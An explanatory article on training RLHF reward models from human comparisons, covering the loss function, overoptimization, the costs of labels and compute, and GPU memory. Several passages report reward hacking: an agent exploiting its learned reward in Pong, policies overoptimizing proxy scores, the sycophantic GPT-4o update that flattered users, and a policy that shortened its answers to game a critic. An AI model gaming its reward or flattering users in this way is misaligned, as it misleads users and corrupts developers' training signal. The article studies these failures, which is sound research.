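# Training reward models from human comparisons: what they cost, how large they should be, and when to stop training them

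## What is a reward model, and how is it trained from human comparisons?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, an estimate of how much people would like that answer. It learns from comparisons in which a person reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. Developers then use its scores to train another network, the language model that will answer users. This step uses reinforcement learning, which trains a system by trial and reward, and the language model being trained is called the policy. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

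Nathan Lambert's online RLHF Book traces the method from control problems through text summarisation to ChatGPT, whose release made the method famous. Developers now use it as one of several methods for training a language model after pretraining, the long first phase in which the model learns to predict text. Lambert lists it alongside fine-tuning on example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics.

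### The three stages

Most accounts of RLHF start with how OpenAI trained InstructGPT, the predecessor to ChatGPT, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022). The team began with GPT-3, which continues whatever text it receives. They hired about 40 contractors to write good answers, then fine-tuned GPT-3 to imitate those answers, using roughly 13,000 prompts. This produced a starting policy that responds to instructions in the expected form.

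To provide training data for the reward model, the contractors ranked between four and nine answers to the same prompt. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 comparisons, so four answers give 6 and nine give 36. The training set covered about 33,000 prompts.

In the reinforcement learning stage, the policy answers prompts from another set of about 31,000, and the reward model scores each answer. An algorithm then adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely, with no human labeling at this stage. Contractors preferred the finished 175-billion-parameter model's answers to those of GPT-3, which is the same size, about 85% of the time. Developers can also repeat the process by collecting new comparisons of the improved policy's answers and training a new reward model on them.

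### Why train a scorer at all?

Reinforcement learning needs far more reward judgements than people can give. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) worked on simulated robots and Atari games, where a system may need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience, and they called direct human reward "prohibitively expensive". They showed contractors pairs of video clips one or two seconds long and asked which was better, which took three to five seconds a pair. They then trained a reward model on those choices and used it to do the rest of the scoring.

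"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" trained agents on eight simulated robotics tasks using 700 human comparisons per task. The agents nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning with access to the true reward. People gave feedback on less than 1% of the agents' interactions, and the team estimated that the method reduced the feedback needed by a factor of roughly 1,000. A simulated hopping robot also learned to do backflips, a task with no hand-written reward function, from 900 comparisons collected in under an hour. The team asked for comparisons instead of numerical scores because people found it much easier to be consistent when choosing the better of two clips.

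Text adds another difficulty because there is no true reward to fall back on. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) tested ROUGE, a standard formula that measures how much a summary overlaps with one written by a person. ROUGE agreed with human labellers on about 57% of comparisons between summaries from models that had only imitated examples. On summaries from policies trained with human feedback, its agreement fell to about 50%, no better than chance, while their reward models agreed with labellers 62% of the time. The reward model therefore stands in for the labeller during training, and it predicts the labeller's choices better than ROUGE does on these summaries.

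### The network and its loss

A language model normally ends in a layer that turns its internal state into a probability for every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). To make a reward model, developers replace that layer with one that has a single output. Stiennon and colleagues started from their fine-tuned summariser and gave the new layer random weights. The network processes the prompt and the whole answer, and the number it produces at the final token is the score.

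Comparisons don't come with scores attached, so training needs a rule that connects the two. The usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952. It gives each item a positive strength p and sets the probability that item i beats item j at

P(i beats j) = p_i / (p_i + p_j).

A neural network's output can be negative, so write each strength as p = e^r, where r is the score. Lambert, in *Lecture 2*, of a course based on his book, goes through the remaining algebra. Dividing the top and bottom of the fraction by e^(r_i) gives

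P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_i − r_j)) = σ(r_i − r_j),

where σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. Chess players will recognise the idea: as Christiano and colleagues point out, a gap in Elo ratings predicts the chance of winning in the same way.

Training looks for the weights that make the recorded human choices as probable as possible. Taking the logarithm turns a product of many probabilities into a sum, and flipping the sign turns the maximum into a minimum. The loss on one comparison is then

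loss = −log σ(r_chosen − r_rejected).

The difference inside the brackets is the margin. Three values show how the loss behaves:

| Margin (chosen minus rejected) | Probability given to the human's choice | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.313 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 |
| −1 | 0.269 | 1.313 |

At a margin of 0, the loss is log 2. This is the loss of a model that gives every answer the same score, which makes it a useful baseline for reading training curves. The loss rises by 0.620 when the margin drops from 0 to −1, but falls by only 0.380 when the margin increases from 0 to 1. At a margin of −5 the loss is about 5.007, so a few confident mistakes can outweigh many correct predictions.

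Bradley-Terry is an assumption about how people choose, and Lambert describes it as a useful approximation. It fits careless errors badly. Under the formula, the chance that someone picks the worse answer shrinks towards zero as the gap in scores grows, but real labellers make mistakes at some steady rate however obvious the choice. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming that 10% of responses were random.

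The loss depends only on the difference between the chosen and rejected answers' scores. Adding a constant k to all the scores for a prompt leaves this margin unchanged, because (r_chosen + k) − (r_rejected + k) = r_chosen − r_rejected. Scores of 2 and 1 therefore produce the same loss, 0.313, as scores of 102 and 101. Because the scores have no natural zero, a model trained on comparisons may score one prompt's answer 3 and another's 1 without the first answer being better. Developers set the zero by convention. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that the contractors' own demonstrations averaged 0.

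### Using the scores

The algorithm in the early language-model pipelines was PPO, short for proximal policy optimization. It involves four networks:

- The policy writes answers, one token at a time. PPO updates its weights.
- The reward model scores each finished answer. Its weights stay fixed.
- The critic, or value model, predicts at each token how much reward is still to come. PPO uses the gap between prediction and outcome to decide which tokens to make more likely, and it trains the critic along with the policy.
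- The reference model is a frozen copy of the starting policy. It shows how far the policy has moved.

The critic is there because the reward arrives only at the end of an answer, so it doesn't show which of several hundred tokens contributed to it. Stiennon and colleagues gave the critic its own weights because updates to a shared network could damage the policy early in training. They initialised it from the reward model, as Ouyang and colleagues did later. The critic is therefore another large network, and all four networks take up memory.

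The reference model enters through a penalty. For a prompt x and answer y, the quantity that PPO maximises is

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)],

where π(y|x) is the probability that the policy writes y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability for the same answer, and β sets the strength of the penalty. If the policy has become 100 times likelier than the reference model to write some answer, that answer loses 4.6β points. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log ratio is the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another. Stiennon and colleagues gave two reasons for the penalty. It discourages the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of answer, and it keeps the answers close to those on which the reward model trained.

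A simpler way to use a reward model is best-of-n, which leaves the policy unchanged, draws n answers to each prompt and keeps the one with the highest score. It needs no critic or further training, but every reply requires generating n answers. Its KL divergence from the original policy is log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 1.8 for n = 16 and 5.9 for n = 1,000. PPO typically moves much further from the original policy for a similar gain, so KL divergence is a poor measure for comparing the two methods.

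### Measuring true quality with a gold reward model

The reward model only approximates what people want, and the approximation fails if a policy is optimized too hard for high scores. Using human labels to find out how much optimization is too much would mean collecting judgements at many points along many training runs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) avoided this expense by using a model in place of the people.

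"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" treated the scores of InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model as the truth. This gold reward model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, marking the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. The paper trained smaller reward models, from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on 90% of these comparisons and measured their loss on the rest. It then optimised a policy against one of the smaller models, the proxy, using either PPO or best-of-n, and scored the resulting answers with both models. Because the gold score plays no part in the optimisation, it can be used to measure true quality throughout without paying people to label answers.

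The proxy score went on rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL divergence, Gao and colleagues fitted the gold score with

d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and d(α − β log d) for PPO.

Here α reflects the early gain, and β (unrelated to the penalty above) reflects how quickly the proxy's errors reduce that gain. The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope is zero, at d = α/(2β), so halving β doubles the distance a policy can move before the gain starts to shrink. The team chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, then checked its predictions up to n = 60,000.

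The curves are better evidence for the general pattern than for where the peak will lie with human labels, because the experiment is simpler than real labelling. Its gold labels never contradict one another, whereas Ouyang and colleagues' contractors agreed with each other only about 73% of the time. Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may make correlated errors, and that the experiment leaves out any gap between what labellers pick and what people want.

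The same rise and fall does appear when people judge the results, though. Stiennon and colleagues trained summarisation policies against an early reward model, using penalties of different strengths, and had labellers compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimisation improved the summaries, but heavier optimisation made them worse, and eventually higher reward model scores went with lower human preference.

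### Overfitting and overoptimization

Researchers call this rise and fall overoptimization, and it is easy to confuse with overfitting.

A reward model overfits during training when it learns accidental features of the comparisons in its training set and its predictions get worse on held-out comparisons. These are human choices that developers keep out of the training set so they can check for overfitting. Christiano and colleagues held out about 37% of the data for each of their reward models and tuned the training to keep the held-out loss between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

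Overoptimization happens later, while the policy is learning and the reward model's weights are fixed. Every reward model overrates some answers, and training pushes the policy towards them. In one of Christiano and colleagues' experiments, the reward model for the game Pong learned only from comparisons collected at the start of training. The agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, which produced rallies that went on indefinitely.

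In *Lecture 9* of the same course, Lambert describes overoptimization as a problem of measurement rather than generalisation, because the policy does get better at earning the score but the score is the wrong target. That seems right about the policy but slightly oversimplified about the reward model, which can fail to generalise. Gao and colleagues blame most of the eventual decline on answers drifting away from the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, for example, a reward model may keep rewarding length well after it stops helping. Held-out comparisons drawn from the old policy's answers won't reveal this failure, because they contain few answers of the kind the new policy writes.

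Lambert gives an example from a deployed product, the GPT-4o update of April 2025. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model flattered users and endorsed almost anything they said. As he reads OpenAI's account, a reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks had outweighed the main rewards. Offline tests had looked good, and users in trials had preferred the new version.

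He calls the KL penalty the main tool against overoptimization in practice, but Gao and colleagues' results suggest that it may have little advantage over stopping the run early. In their runs, the gold score depended only on how far the policy had moved from its starting point, whatever the strength of the penalty. They caution that this finding may be sensitive to their training settings.

Anyone with a set of comparisons has to decide whether to train a separate reward model at all, since methods such as direct preference optimization (DPO) train the policy on the comparisons without one. If they do train one, they also have to decide when to stop. Held-out loss shows when the reward model has begun to overfit, but the version with the lowest loss may not be the best at guiding a policy, because the policy may produce answers that the held-out comparisons don't contain.

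## What do the comparisons and the training run cost?

Developers who train a separate reward model pay people to compare answers, then pay for the GPUs that train the model on those comparisons. The comparisons cost far more than the training. At the better-documented prices, 100,000 comparisons cost between $10,000 and $155,000, and one training run over them takes about six hours on a single GPU.

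### Dataset sizes and prices

Published projects have used from about a hundred thousand to about a million comparisons. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) counts 92,842 training comparisons, after some exclusions, in the data that Stiennon and colleagues released with their summarisation work. The validation sets hold another 84,625, so nearly half of the labels were used mainly for evaluation rather than training. Ouyang and colleagues' 33,000 ranked prompts contain 198,000 comparisons if every ranking had four answers, and 1.19 million if every ranking had nine. For Meta's Llama 2 (2023), the blog post *The Economics of Alignment* gives about 1 million.

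*Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which describes a family of reward models, reports that its human comparisons cost $0.10 to $0.70 each and took between ten seconds and five minutes. Fewer than 20 trained annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 comparisons a week for roughly nine months, or around 100,000 in total.

Other estimates are higher. *Human or Synthetic?* (2026) divides the annotation cost of an earlier dataset by its number of samples to get $1.30 to $1.55. The figure estimates what a developer would pay to commission similar data, and it covers only the annotators' labour. *The Economics of Alignment* uses $0.67, which it attributes to a 2024 paper by Lee and colleagues, and lists coordination, quality control and the labelling platform as further expenses.

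A contractor who ranks nine answers produces 36 comparisons in one sitting, but Ouyang and colleagues noted that comparisons from the same ranking are highly correlated. A reward model learns less from these than it would from 36 comparisons on different prompts, so dividing the contractor's pay by 36 makes comparisons look cheaper than they are.

### The training run

A standard rule of thumb puts training at 6 operations per parameter per token. Two of these belong to the forward pass, which produces the score, and four to the backward pass, which works out how to change the weights. Take 100,000 comparisons, each with two answers of 1,000 tokens, and a reward model with 7 billion parameters. One pass over the data covers 2 × 10^8 tokens and needs

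6 × (7 × 10^9) × (2 × 10^8) = 8.4 × 10^18 operations.

A GPU that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations a second finishes in 21,000 seconds, or 5.8 hours. If the model needs more memory than one GPU has, developers can spread the run over several, and the total number of operations stays about the same. Suppose, to be generous, that an hour of GPU time costs $10. The run then costs $58, which compares with the labels as follows:

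| Price per comparison | Cost of 100,000 comparisons | Multiple of a $58 training run |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $10,000 | about 170 |
| $0.70 | $70,000 | about 1,200 |
| $1.55 | $155,000 | about 2,700 |

Developers usually train a reward model more than once, because they have to try out settings such as the learning rate. Even a hundred runs at this price would cost $5,800, less than the cheapest labels in the table.

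The run also takes little computation compared with the other stages of RLHF. The example above comes to about 0.1 petaflop/s-days, where one petaflop/s-day is 10^15 operations a second for a day, or 8.64 × 10^19 operations. Ouyang and colleagues reported that pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, fine-tuning the 175-billion-parameter model on demonstrations took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60.

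The team's own reward model had 6 billion parameters. The 33,000 prompts had four to nine answers each, or 132,000 to 297,000 answers in total. At 1,000 tokens an answer, one pass through the data takes an estimated 0.06 to 0.12 petaflop/s-days, at most about a five-hundredth of the compute for the reinforcement learning stage. The estimate counts answers rather than comparisons because the team processed all the comparisons from a prompt together, so each answer went through the network once per pass. If the team had processed each comparison separately, every answer to a nine-answer prompt would have gone through eight times.

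Reinforcement learning runs have since grown much larger. The RLHF Book gives 147,000 GPU-hours for the reinforcement learning of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model from 2025. That is about 25,000 times as many as the example run used. DeepSeek-R1 is best known for training on tasks that a program can check, so the figure shows the scale of current training runs, not how much compute RLHF takes.

### What more labels buy

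A reward model may learn almost nothing from a very small dataset. When Gao and colleagues trained reward models on different numbers of comparisons, models of every size stayed close to chance until they had about 2,000. Beyond that, all of them improved with more data, and the larger ones generally improved faster. Making four passes over a dataset did not make up for it being a quarter of the size. The larger models did not need many fewer comparisons than the small ones to rise above chance, but the team warned that this result contradicted some of its other internal findings and might be specific to the set-up.

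Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for how the gain depends on the number of comparisons. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*. They trained reward models of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters. They then used each reward model to pick the best of n answers to each of 128 new prompts, with n up to 8,192, and recorded the highest average gold score across all values of n.

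They found that this peak gain grows roughly as √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. The table shows how well this and other curves fit some of their results, measured by R², the share of the variation that a curve accounts for. In the rows with noisy labels, the gold model's preferences were random in the way Bradley-Terry assumes, and this randomness changed 33.6% of the labels. "Tilting" replaces best-of-n with a weighted average that favours high-scoring answers, which is an idealised version of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty.

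| Reward model | Labels | Method | √(log M) | log M | √M | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | exact | best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | noisy | best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
| 4B | exact | tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

The data clearly rule out growth in proportion to M or √M, but they don't settle the choice between √(log M) and log M. The two fit equally well at 0.6 billion parameters, and √(log M) fits consistently better only for the larger models with exact labels.

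Returns diminish steeply on either curve. Going from 1,000 to 2,000 comparisons raises √(log M) by 0.129, while going from 100,000 to 200,000 raises it by 0.101. The second increase gives about four-fifths as much improvement but takes a hundred times as many new labels, which at $1.30 each cost $130,000 instead of $1,300.

The theoretical argument for the formula treats choosing an answer as picking a winner from a set of random numbers. Suppose the true rewards of all possible answers are independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and a fraction p of these answers is relevant to any given prompt.

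M comparisons involve at most 2M answers. The labels carry no information about the others, so picking one of those earns only the average reward. A policy can do better only by picking from the answers that are both relevant and in the dataset, and there are on average at most 2pM of these. The best of m draws from a normal distribution is expected to lie no more than σ√(2 log m) above the mean. Allowing for the fact that the number of relevant answers varies, Aouad and colleagues obtain

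gain ≤ σ√(2 log(1 + 2pM)).

How far a policy moves from its starting point also limits its gain. If the starting policy contains no information about the rewards, a policy within a KL divergence of K from it can gain at most σ√(2K), however many labels there are. The smaller of the two limits applies.

Any strategy that uses its labels well performs close to this bound. For example, a developer could use the M comparisons to compare every pair among about √(2M) answers, which gives a full ranking, and then pick the highest-ranked relevant answer. For large M and K, this comes within a factor of √2 of the bound, because log √M is half of log M. The same holds for noisy labels if the developer ranks answers by how often they win.

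Aouad and colleagues conclude that K, the KL divergence allowed for the policy, should grow in step with log(pM). Ten times as many comparisons would justify raising K by about 2.3.

The weak point in this argument is the assumption that labels give no information about answers outside the dataset. Reward models are useful because they generalise to new answers, and all the answers in the team's tests were new. The fraction p represents generalisation only loosely. The gold scores weren't quite normally distributed either. So the measured curves are better evidence for the formula than the proof is.

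The experiment also has limits. The team used no human labels and trained no policy. Each prompt supplied 300 comparisons, so the number of prompts grew with the number of comparisons, from two in the smallest dataset to 1,000 in the largest. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the greater variety of prompts. A developer who labels one pair on each of 300,000 prompts could see a different curve.

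The ten 0.6-billion-parameter models, including one trained on just 600 comparisons, lie close to a single smooth curve with no flat stretch at the start. The 2,000-comparison threshold may therefore apply only to the older models that Gao and colleagues used, although one experiment measured loss and the other measured the gain after optimisation. It seems unwise to treat the threshold as a general minimum.

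### Choosing which pairs to label

If extra labels help so little, a developer might do better to choose more carefully which pairs to label. In active selection, the developer trains the reward model on the labels collected so far, and an algorithm uses the model to decide which pairs people should compare next.

Zhao and Jun (2026) argue in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* that the best pairs to label are those whose winner is still in doubt. For every unlabelled pair, the reward model estimates the margin between the two answers, with a range of uncertainty around the estimate. If the whole range lies above zero, the model can already predict the winner, and a label would add little even if the range is wide. Their simpler algorithm picks the pair with the largest value of D − |m|, where m is the estimated margin and D is the distance from m to either end of the range.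 Many earlier methods use only D, while a common rule called uncertainty sampling uses only m.

They construct an example in which this makes a large difference. It has d unrelated kinds of pair, all with a true margin of 1 except one near-tie with a small margin ε. A method that uses only D spreads its labels evenly and needs on the order of d/ε² of them, whereas the new algorithm needs d + 1/ε². With d = 100 and ε = 0.1, that is 10,000 labels against 200, ignoring constants and logarithmic terms.

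The gains on real data look more modest. Zhao and Jun tested the algorithm on human comparisons released by Anthropic, and its reward models predicted held-out choices more accurately than those from five other selection methods, including random choice. They also picked better answers in best-of-8, as judged by two larger reward models, though some differences were within the margin of error. All the methods used the same number of labels, so the results don't translate directly into a percentage saving. Zhao and Jun trained only the final scoring layer on top of a frozen 2-billion-parameter language model, and full training may behave differently.

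*ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) uses active selection to choose which two models' answers to compare on each prompt. However, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) compared active with random selection on 12 simulated control tasks, and its own active method did far worse than random on two of them. Although these were not language tasks, the results are a reason to keep a randomly chosen batch for comparison.

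### Labels written by AI

Having a language model do the labelling saves much more. In *Human or Synthetic?*, an 8-billion-parameter model generated the conversations and a 32-billion-parameter model chose between the answers. The total cost was $0.0102 per pair for helpfulness data and $0.0194 per pair for summarisation data. At those prices, 100,000 comparisons would cost between $1,020 and $1,940.

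The size of this saving depends on the price of human labels. Helpfulness labels are about 130 to 150 times cheaper than the paper's own estimate for human labels, but only 10 to 70 times cheaper than the prices in *Skywork-Reward-V2*. *The Economics of Alignment* puts the saving at elevenfold.

Cheaper labels save money only if they are good enough, and human labels still seem to matter. The Skywork team put fewer than 500,000 pairs through full human verification and curated tens of millions more automatically. Human effort went into only a couple of percent of the final pool, yet the team credits it with most of the gain in performance. Careful curation also reduced the amount of data needed. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on 290,000 pairs, 1.8% of a curated set of 16 million, beat the best earlier open reward model, which had 70 billion parameters. According to the RLHF Book,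 it is not known how leading developers divide the work between people and AI.

### Costs that remain without a reward model

*How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) explains that DPO-style methods need the same comparisons as a reward model, so leaving out the reward model does not avoid the cost of labeling. That cost is a reason against a separate reward model only if the reward model needs more labels than the alternative.

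A project might need more comparisons if developers have to collect new ones as the policy changes. The RLHF Book says that reports on Llama 2 and early versions of Claude describe several rounds of training, but that the need for fresh data is poorly documented. A reward model can, however, get more use out of existing labels by scoring new answers.

That scoring requires only the forward pass, which takes 2 operations per parameter per token, so a 7-billion-parameter reward model uses 1.4 × 10^13 operations to score a 1,000-token answer. Scoring 600,000 such answers takes as much computation as the training run in the example above.

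## How much memory does a separate reward model add?

During reinforcement learning, the reward model only scores answers and its weights stay fixed, so it needs 2 bytes of GPU memory per parameter, or 14 GB at 7 billion parameters. Training updates both the policy and the critic that PPO uses, so each needs about nine times as much memory per parameter. Most of the memory PPO adds beyond the policy's own therefore goes to the critic, but early pipelines created the critic by copying the reward model, so a larger reward model also meant a larger critic.

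### Bytes per parameter

Developers usually train in mixed precision. The GPU does most of its arithmetic on 16-bit numbers and keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't rounded away. Adam, the usual optimizer, also stores two running averages for every weight, one of its gradient and one of the gradient's square.

| What the GPU holds | Bytes per parameter |
|---|---|
| 16-bit weights | 2 |
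| 32-bit gradients | 4 |
| 32-bit copy of the weights | 4 |
| Adam's two running averages | 8 |
| Total for a model in training | 18 |

Some sources give 16 bytes per parameter because they count gradients as 16-bit numbers, which take 2 bytes each instead of 4. *Unlocking the Critic* (Li, Li et al., 2026) uses 16 bytes for a model in training and 2 for a frozen one, which needs only the memory in the first row of the table.

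PPO with four 7-billion-parameter networks then needs 126 GB each for the policy and critic, and 14 GB each for the reference and reward models. The total is 280 GB, or 252 GB with 16-bit gradients. The reward model accounts for 5% of the 280 GB and the critic for 45%.

### A 70-billion-parameter policy

The same arithmetic for a larger policy shows how much the memory requirement depends on the method. Memory figures are in GB, and the last column gives the minimum number of 80 GB GPUs needed to hold the total.

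| Set-up | Policy | Critic | Reference | Reward model | Total | GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, 70B reward model and critic | 1,260 | 1,260 | 140 | 140 | 2,800 | 35 |
| PPO, 7B reward model and critic | 1,260 | 126 | 140 | 14 | 1,540 | 20 |
| No critic, 70B reward model | 1,260 | – | 140 | 140 | 1,540 | 20 |
| DPO | 1,260 | – | 140 | – | 1,400 | 18 |
| DPO, reference probabilities computed beforehand | 1,260 | – | – | – | 1,260 | 16 |

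DPO doesn't need to keep the reference model in memory during training because it trains on a fixed set of answers. A developer can compute the reference model's probabilities for those answers once, save them and unload the model. A PPO policy generates new answers at every step, so a run with a KL penalty has to keep the reference model available.

The reward model itself adds 140 GB, or 10%, which is the difference between the set-up without a critic and ordinary DPO. A 7-billion-parameter reward model would add 14 GB, or 1%. Memory is therefore a strong reason to choose DPO over PPO with a full-sized critic, but a weak reason to choose it over a method without a critic.

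The table leaves out activations and the generation cache, which can both take up a lot of memory. Activations are the intermediate results that the backward pass needs. The generation cache holds results for earlier tokens so that the policy doesn't have to reprocess the whole text for each new one. Both grow with the length of the answers and the number of answers a GPU handles at once. Santacroce, Lu and colleagues (2023) estimate in *Efficient RLHF* that full PPO with 7-billion-parameter models needs 112 GB per GPU for the models and another 101 GB for activations. They could not fit that run on their eight 80 GB GPUs, so they scaled the figures up from a 1.3-billion-parameter model. Their estimate suggests that activations can take nearly as much memory as the models.

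### The critic's inherited size

In Santacroce and colleagues' account of standard PPO, the critic starts as a copy of the reward model. Weights can only be copied between networks of the same shape, so a larger reward model requires a larger critic.

Each extra parameter in the reward model then adds 20 bytes, 2 in the reward model and 18 in the critic. Shrinking both from 70 billion to 7 billion parameters removes 63 billion from each, which saves 1,260 GB. Deleting a 70-billion-parameter critic happens to save the same amount, which is why two rows of the table have the same total. OpenAI used a 6-billion-parameter reward model for InstructGPT, which kept the critic small too, even though the policy had 175 billion parameters.

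PPO doesn't require the match. *OPPO* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2025) added the critic to the policy as an extra output, which takes almost no additional memory, but the critic's updates can then damage the policy.

### One network with several adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a network and trains small matrices, called adapters, attached to its layers. Only the adapters need gradients and optimizer state. If all four networks start from the same base, a developer can also load only one copy of the base.

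Santacroce and colleagues, at Microsoft, did this in two steps. PPO with LoRA normally still loads four copies of the base model. With Llama 7B, they measured 53.2 GB per GPU for the models, close to the 56 GB that four frozen copies would take by the count above. The first step uses the fact that the policy and the reference model differ only in the policy's adapters. Switching those adapters off turns the policy back into the reference model, and switching off the critic's adapters likewise recovers the reward model. This leaves two copies in memory instead of four and saves about 20% of the memory.

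The second step merges the remaining two copies. Before reinforcement learning, the team trained a single network with two output layers, one for writing text and one for scoring it. The training loss was the ordinary text-prediction loss on the preferred answer plus about 0.1 times the reward model's comparison loss. During PPO this network stayed frozen, with one set of adapters for the policy and another for the critic. The models' memory use fell from 53.2 GB to 15.9 GB per GPU.

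The team used the freed memory to process four answers at a time instead of one. Total memory use therefore hardly changed (68.0 GB before, 71.1 GB after), but the time per answer fell from 18.75 to 6.47 seconds.

The effect of sharing on quality depended on model size. GPT-4 compared the methods' answers, and for Llama 7B the shared version had an average win rate of 55.5% across four datasets, against 50.7% for PPO with LoRA and four copies. For a 1.3-billion-parameter model on two datasets, the shared version did worse, with 52.3% against 56.6%. Santacroce and colleagues suspect that a small model has too little capacity for both jobs. A version in which the policy and the critic also shared their adapters was unstable and, for Llama 7B, did worse than no reinforcement learning.

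Kutalev and Markoff (2024), in *Investigating on RLHF methodology*, used a similar arrangement for models with 7 and 29 billion parameters. They kept only the fine-tuned starting model in GPU memory and represented the other three networks as adapters and output layers. Training their reward model with adapters gave about the same quality as updating all the weights.

Sharing a base means the reward model has to be the same size as the policy, and it is no longer fully separate because the two have most of their weights in common. Sharing also saves less memory if the reward model would otherwise have been small. For a 70-billion-parameter policy trained with LoRA, four full-sized copies take 560 GB, but the total is 308 GB if the reward model and critic have 7 billion parameters each. One shared copy takes 140 GB, plus the adapters.

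### Doing without the critic

Many developers now remove the critic. The best-known algorithm that does this is group relative policy optimization (GRPO), introduced in 2024. The policy generates several answers to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and GRPO uses the group's average score where PPO would use the critic's prediction. If four answers score 1, 2, 2 and 3, the average is 2 and the scores become −1, 0, 0 and +1. GRPO then divides these by the group's standard deviation, which keeps prompts with widely spread scores from dominating the update.

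This suits a reward model trained on comparisons, because subtracting the group's average cancels any constant the model adds to the scores of all answers to the same prompt. The drawback is that every token in an answer gets the same credit, whereas a critic allows credit to vary by token.

According to Li and colleagues, recent reasoning models and agents are trained without a critic, partly to save memory and partly because researchers found critics unreliable. Yan and colleagues object that critic-free methods can also be unstable and need many answers per prompt. Generating the extra answers takes time, so a longer training run partly offsets the memory saving.

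Li and colleagues also think that some of the instability blamed on critic models has another cause. In their own runs, PPO became unstable when they made 2 to 16 updates on each batch of answers, and was less unstable when they made only one.

They then trained a 4-billion-parameter critic on mathematics problems whose answers a program could check, froze it, and used its prediction at the end of each answer as the only reward. A model in training takes 16 bytes per parameter and a frozen one takes 2, so freezing the critic reduces the total for a policy and critic of the same size from 32 bytes per parameter to 18. Peak memory fell by 9.4 GB on each of eight GPUs, and 300 steps took 281 GPU-hours instead of 388. The resulting policy performed about as well as one trained with the checking program.

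This method has several limitations for RLHF. The critic learned from checked answers rather than human comparisons, and training it and the starting policy took about 900 GPU-hours of ordinary PPO. Its raw predictions also made a poor reward. In an early run, the policy shortened its answers by 73% within 100 steps, and its accuracy fell by 17 percentage points. The team had to correct the predictions for length and reduce them to pass or fail.

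### Moving the reward model off the policy's GPUs

A frozen reward model is easy to run separately from the policy because the two only need to exchange text and scores. Developers can run the reward model on its own GPUs or alternate it with the policy on the same ones.

*Accelerating Long-Tail Generation in Synchronous RLHF Training via Adaptive Tensor Parallelism* (2026) reports that mainstream training frameworks run every stage on one shared pool of GPUs. When the networks take turns, they don't all have to be in GPU memory at once, so the totals in the 70-billion-parameter table are an upper limit. The system that Wu, Chang and colleagues (2025) describe in *G-Core*, used at Tencent, moves the policy to CPU memory once it has written its answers, then loads a generative judge (a language model that gives its verdict as text) to score them.

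Swapping a 32-billion-parameter model takes 30 to 60 seconds, which hardly matters when writing the answers and training on them takes tens of minutes. The delay starts to matter when the system discards prompts on which all the answers succeeded or all failed, because it then has to write and score answers to replacement prompts, with another round of swaps each time. Such prompts become more common as the policy improves. For these runs, Wu and colleagues give the policy and the judge separate GPUs while writing and scoring answers, then use all the GPUs for training. Their system adjusts the split according to how busy each group is.

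*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) works through a hypothetical design for a 70-billion-parameter policy on 72 GPUs. A reward model of the same size takes four dedicated GPUs, or about 6% of the total. It stores each weight in 1 byte instead of 2, so the weights need 70 GB instead of 140 GB.

GPUs reserved for the reward model can sit idle while the policy generates an answer. Yan and colleagues, who gave the reward model one GPU out of eight, reduced this wait by sending it each answer in pieces. The reward model processes one piece while the policy generates the next. It scores the answer after the last piece, so splitting the answer doesn't change the score. Their system also starts a few extra prompts at each step and carries the slowest answers over to the next step.

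Together the two changes made training 1.8 to 2.8 times as fast. For a 7-billion-parameter policy trained on Stack Exchange questions, the time to reach the same reward fell from 4,300 to 2,300 minutes. The largest gain came on mathematics problems, where a rule-based scorer replaced the reward model. Overlapping the reward model's work with other work can't explain that gain, so handling slow answers better probably accounts for much of the improvement.

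### How long scoring takes

Scoring is quick compared with the rest of a training step. Li and colleagues timed the parts of a PPO step with a 4-billion-parameter policy and critic on eight A100 GPUs. Each step processed about 3.9 million tokens.

| Part of the step | Median time (seconds) |
|---|---|
| Writing the answers | 181 |
| Computing the policy's probabilities for them | 43 |
| Critic's forward pass | 38 |
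| Updating the policy | 160 |
| Updating the critic | 151 |
| Whole step | 582 |

This run used a checking program instead of a reward model. A reward model of the same size would need the same kind of forward pass as the critic, which would add about 38 seconds, or 7% of the step. Without a critic, the step would take roughly 393 seconds, and the reward model would add about 10%.

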